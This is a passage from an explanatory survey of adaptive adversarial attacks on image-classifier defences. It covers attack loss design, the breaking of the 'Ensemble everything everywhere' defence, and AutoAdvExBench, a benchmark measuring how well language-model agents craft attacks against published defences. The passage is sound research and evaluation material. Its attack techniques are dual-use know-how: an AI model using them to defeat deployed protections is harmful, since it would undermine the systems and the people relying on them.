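The objective needs care because an attack can maximize it and still fail. The defence that kept 37% accuracy trains one detector per class and answers with the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its inventors attacked it by maximizing the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the true class scores 3 and its closest rival scores 1. Raising the scores to 6 and 5 increases this objective by 4 but leaves the answer right. Changing them to 1.5 and 2 increases it by only 1 but makes the answer wrong. Tramèr and colleagues instead maximized the score of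 one wrong class minus the highest score among all other classes, and repeated the attack for every wrong class.

For the same defence, doubling the number of steps to 200 and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point, which suggests that the attack had converged. A large, unexplained difference between two similar attacks is a reason to inspect the code. In the original test of another defence, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and more than 32% with a margin loss. The code did not take the sign of the gradient, so the perturbation barely changed when the cross-entropy gradient was small.

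Evaluators can also misread a warning sign. The paper on error-correcting codes reported almost 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by half the range, and presented its accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking. True robust accuracy against changes that large is at most about 10%, so the attack was missing adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues traced the fault to a numerically unstable calculation after the last layer and removed that calculation from the attack.

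### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence

"Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defence by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, is a good recent example of both the value and the difficulty of adaptive testing. They claimed robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training.

The defence makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and feeds them to the network together. Small classifiers attached to several layers each score the classes, and an operation called CrossMax combines the scores. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest resulting score across the layers from all of that class's scores. It typically uses the third-highest result for each class as the final score, so that wrong scores from one or two layers can't determine the answer.

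The claim seemed plausible because the defence did well under AutoAttack, and perturbations aimed at a class such as "cat" contained recognizable features of that class, as they often do in robust networks. But *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) found two signs that the original attack was too weak. The loss surface was full of spikes, which largely disappeared after averaging over the defence's randomness. The attack also failed a test in which the evaluator retrains the last layer so that every image has a nearby adversarial example. A sound attack should find all of these examples, but the original found only 60%.

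They then replaced CrossMax with a simple average, attacked that smoother network and tested the resulting images on the original defence. The table shows how accuracy fell as they added each technique, followed by results from a second attack based on APGD:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
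| … computed without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| … with EOT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| … with more averaging and a margin-type loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Adapted APGD | 13.8 | 15.9 |
| Better of the two adaptive attacks on each image | 10.9 | 13.6 |

On CIFAR-100, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues reported a success rate of at most 52% for AutoAttack and over 85% for their adaptive attack. Both rates include the 36% of images that the network misclassified without an attack, so AutoAttack lowered accuracy by at most 16 points and the adaptive attack lowered it by about 50. The test used only 100 images, which gives a standard error of about 5 points near 50% accuracy, but the gap between the attacks is far larger.

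The results apply to networks trained with the public code. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported somewhat higher robustness for larger networks and for adversarially trained versions, but did not release those networks, so the evaluators could not test those claims.

The evaluators' first report was wrong because their attack produced perturbations up to ten times the permitted size. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. With a budget of 8 levels, a pixel value of 120 could rise to 128 in one stage and 136 in the next. Fort found the bug, and the evaluators published a corrected version that also included results from a second team.

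For the corrected PGD attack, one script saved the adversarial images and a separate script tested them against the original defence and data. Comparing each saved image with its original catches this kind of bug immediately, however complicated the attack is.

New randomized defences are still published without a full adaptive test. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) trained a network of coupled oscillators that had 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the version of AutoAttack for randomized networks. Perturbations transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50 lowered accuracy to 70.59%, so AutoAttack must have missed some perturbations that work. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the figure further. They also point out that Square Attack was weaker than the white-box attacks. That would normally be evidence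 against gradient masking, but the transfer result is a reason to doubt it here.

### AutoAdvExBench and automated evaluation

If software could design adaptive attacks, researchers could easily test every defence with one. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language-model agents can do this. An agent receives a defence's code, the perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and can also receive the paper describing the defence. It must return altered images within the budget, and it succeeds if the defence's accuracy on them is less than half its clean accuracy.

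The benchmark has 51 implementations of published defences, covering 46 papers. To find them, the team searched more than 600,000 papers and identified 211 sufficiently different defences with public code, but most of that code did not run even after hours of work. Another 24 defences come from a self-study course that rewrote published ideas as short, clear exercises.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues divided the work into four tasks: run the defence on an image, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM and extend the attack to PGD. The table shows how many of the 51 published implementations each model handled at each stage:

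| Model | Runs | Differentiable | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| o1 | 18 | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| o3-mini | 14 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 22 | 13 | 11 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 11 successes, or about 21%. In 29 of its 40 failures, it never computed a usable gradient, so handling research code was a larger obstacle than attacking the network. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacks.

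The exercises were much easier than the published implementations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises but only 6 of the 51 published implementations (the paper also gives 9 in one place). Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke only 13 exercises, although it did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the published code. Results on simplified code are therefore a poor guide to how useful an agent would be to an evaluator.

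A perfect score may be impossible, because some defences may really be robust. The original TRADES network at β = 6 would count as broken only if its accuracy fell below 42.46%, and AutoAttack reduces it only to 53.08%. These results date from March 2025, and language models have improved a lot since then, so 21% should not be taken as a limit for current agents.

### Dependence on the evaluator's skill

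Adaptive tests have no standard procedure, so their results depend on who runs them. For one version of ME-Net, a randomized defence that reconstructs partly masked images, the original paper reported 35% accuracy, while Tramèr and colleagues measured 15%. If an evaluator spent a day attacking a network trained with β = 3 and a week attacking one trained with β = 6, the difference in their scores could reflect effort more than robustness. RobustBench avoids this by running the same attacks on every network.

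The attacker's skill matters much less once an attack has succeeded, because anyone can check the saved images. A valid adversarial example shows that the network fails on that image.

Finding a successful attack may also take less inventiveness than it once did. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues used only known techniques, and they describe the work as mainly applying them rigorously. The two attacks in their report came from different teams and gave accuracies within 2.5 points of each other on both datasets. This is some evidence that skilled evaluators can agree, although both attacks replaced CrossMax.

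The objection is strongest when an adaptive attack fails, because the failure could mean that the defence is robust or that the evaluator missed something. A partial check that doesn't depend on trusting the evaluator is to retrain the network's last layer so that adversarial examples are certain to exist, then run the attack on the retrained network. An attack that doesn't find them is too weak, but one that does could still miss adversarial examples on the original network. Evaluators should therefore report their failed attacks too, so that others can see what hasn't been tried.

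Tramèr and colleagues recommend that papers proposing a defence focus entirely on adaptive attacks and move standard ones to an appendix. This makes sense for a defence with new components, but it is less suitable for comparing values of β, because the networks share a design and the evaluator needs comparable measurements. The evaluator can instead run AutoAttack on every network and, if any result looks suspicious, design an adaptive attack and run it on all of them with the same number of steps and restarts.
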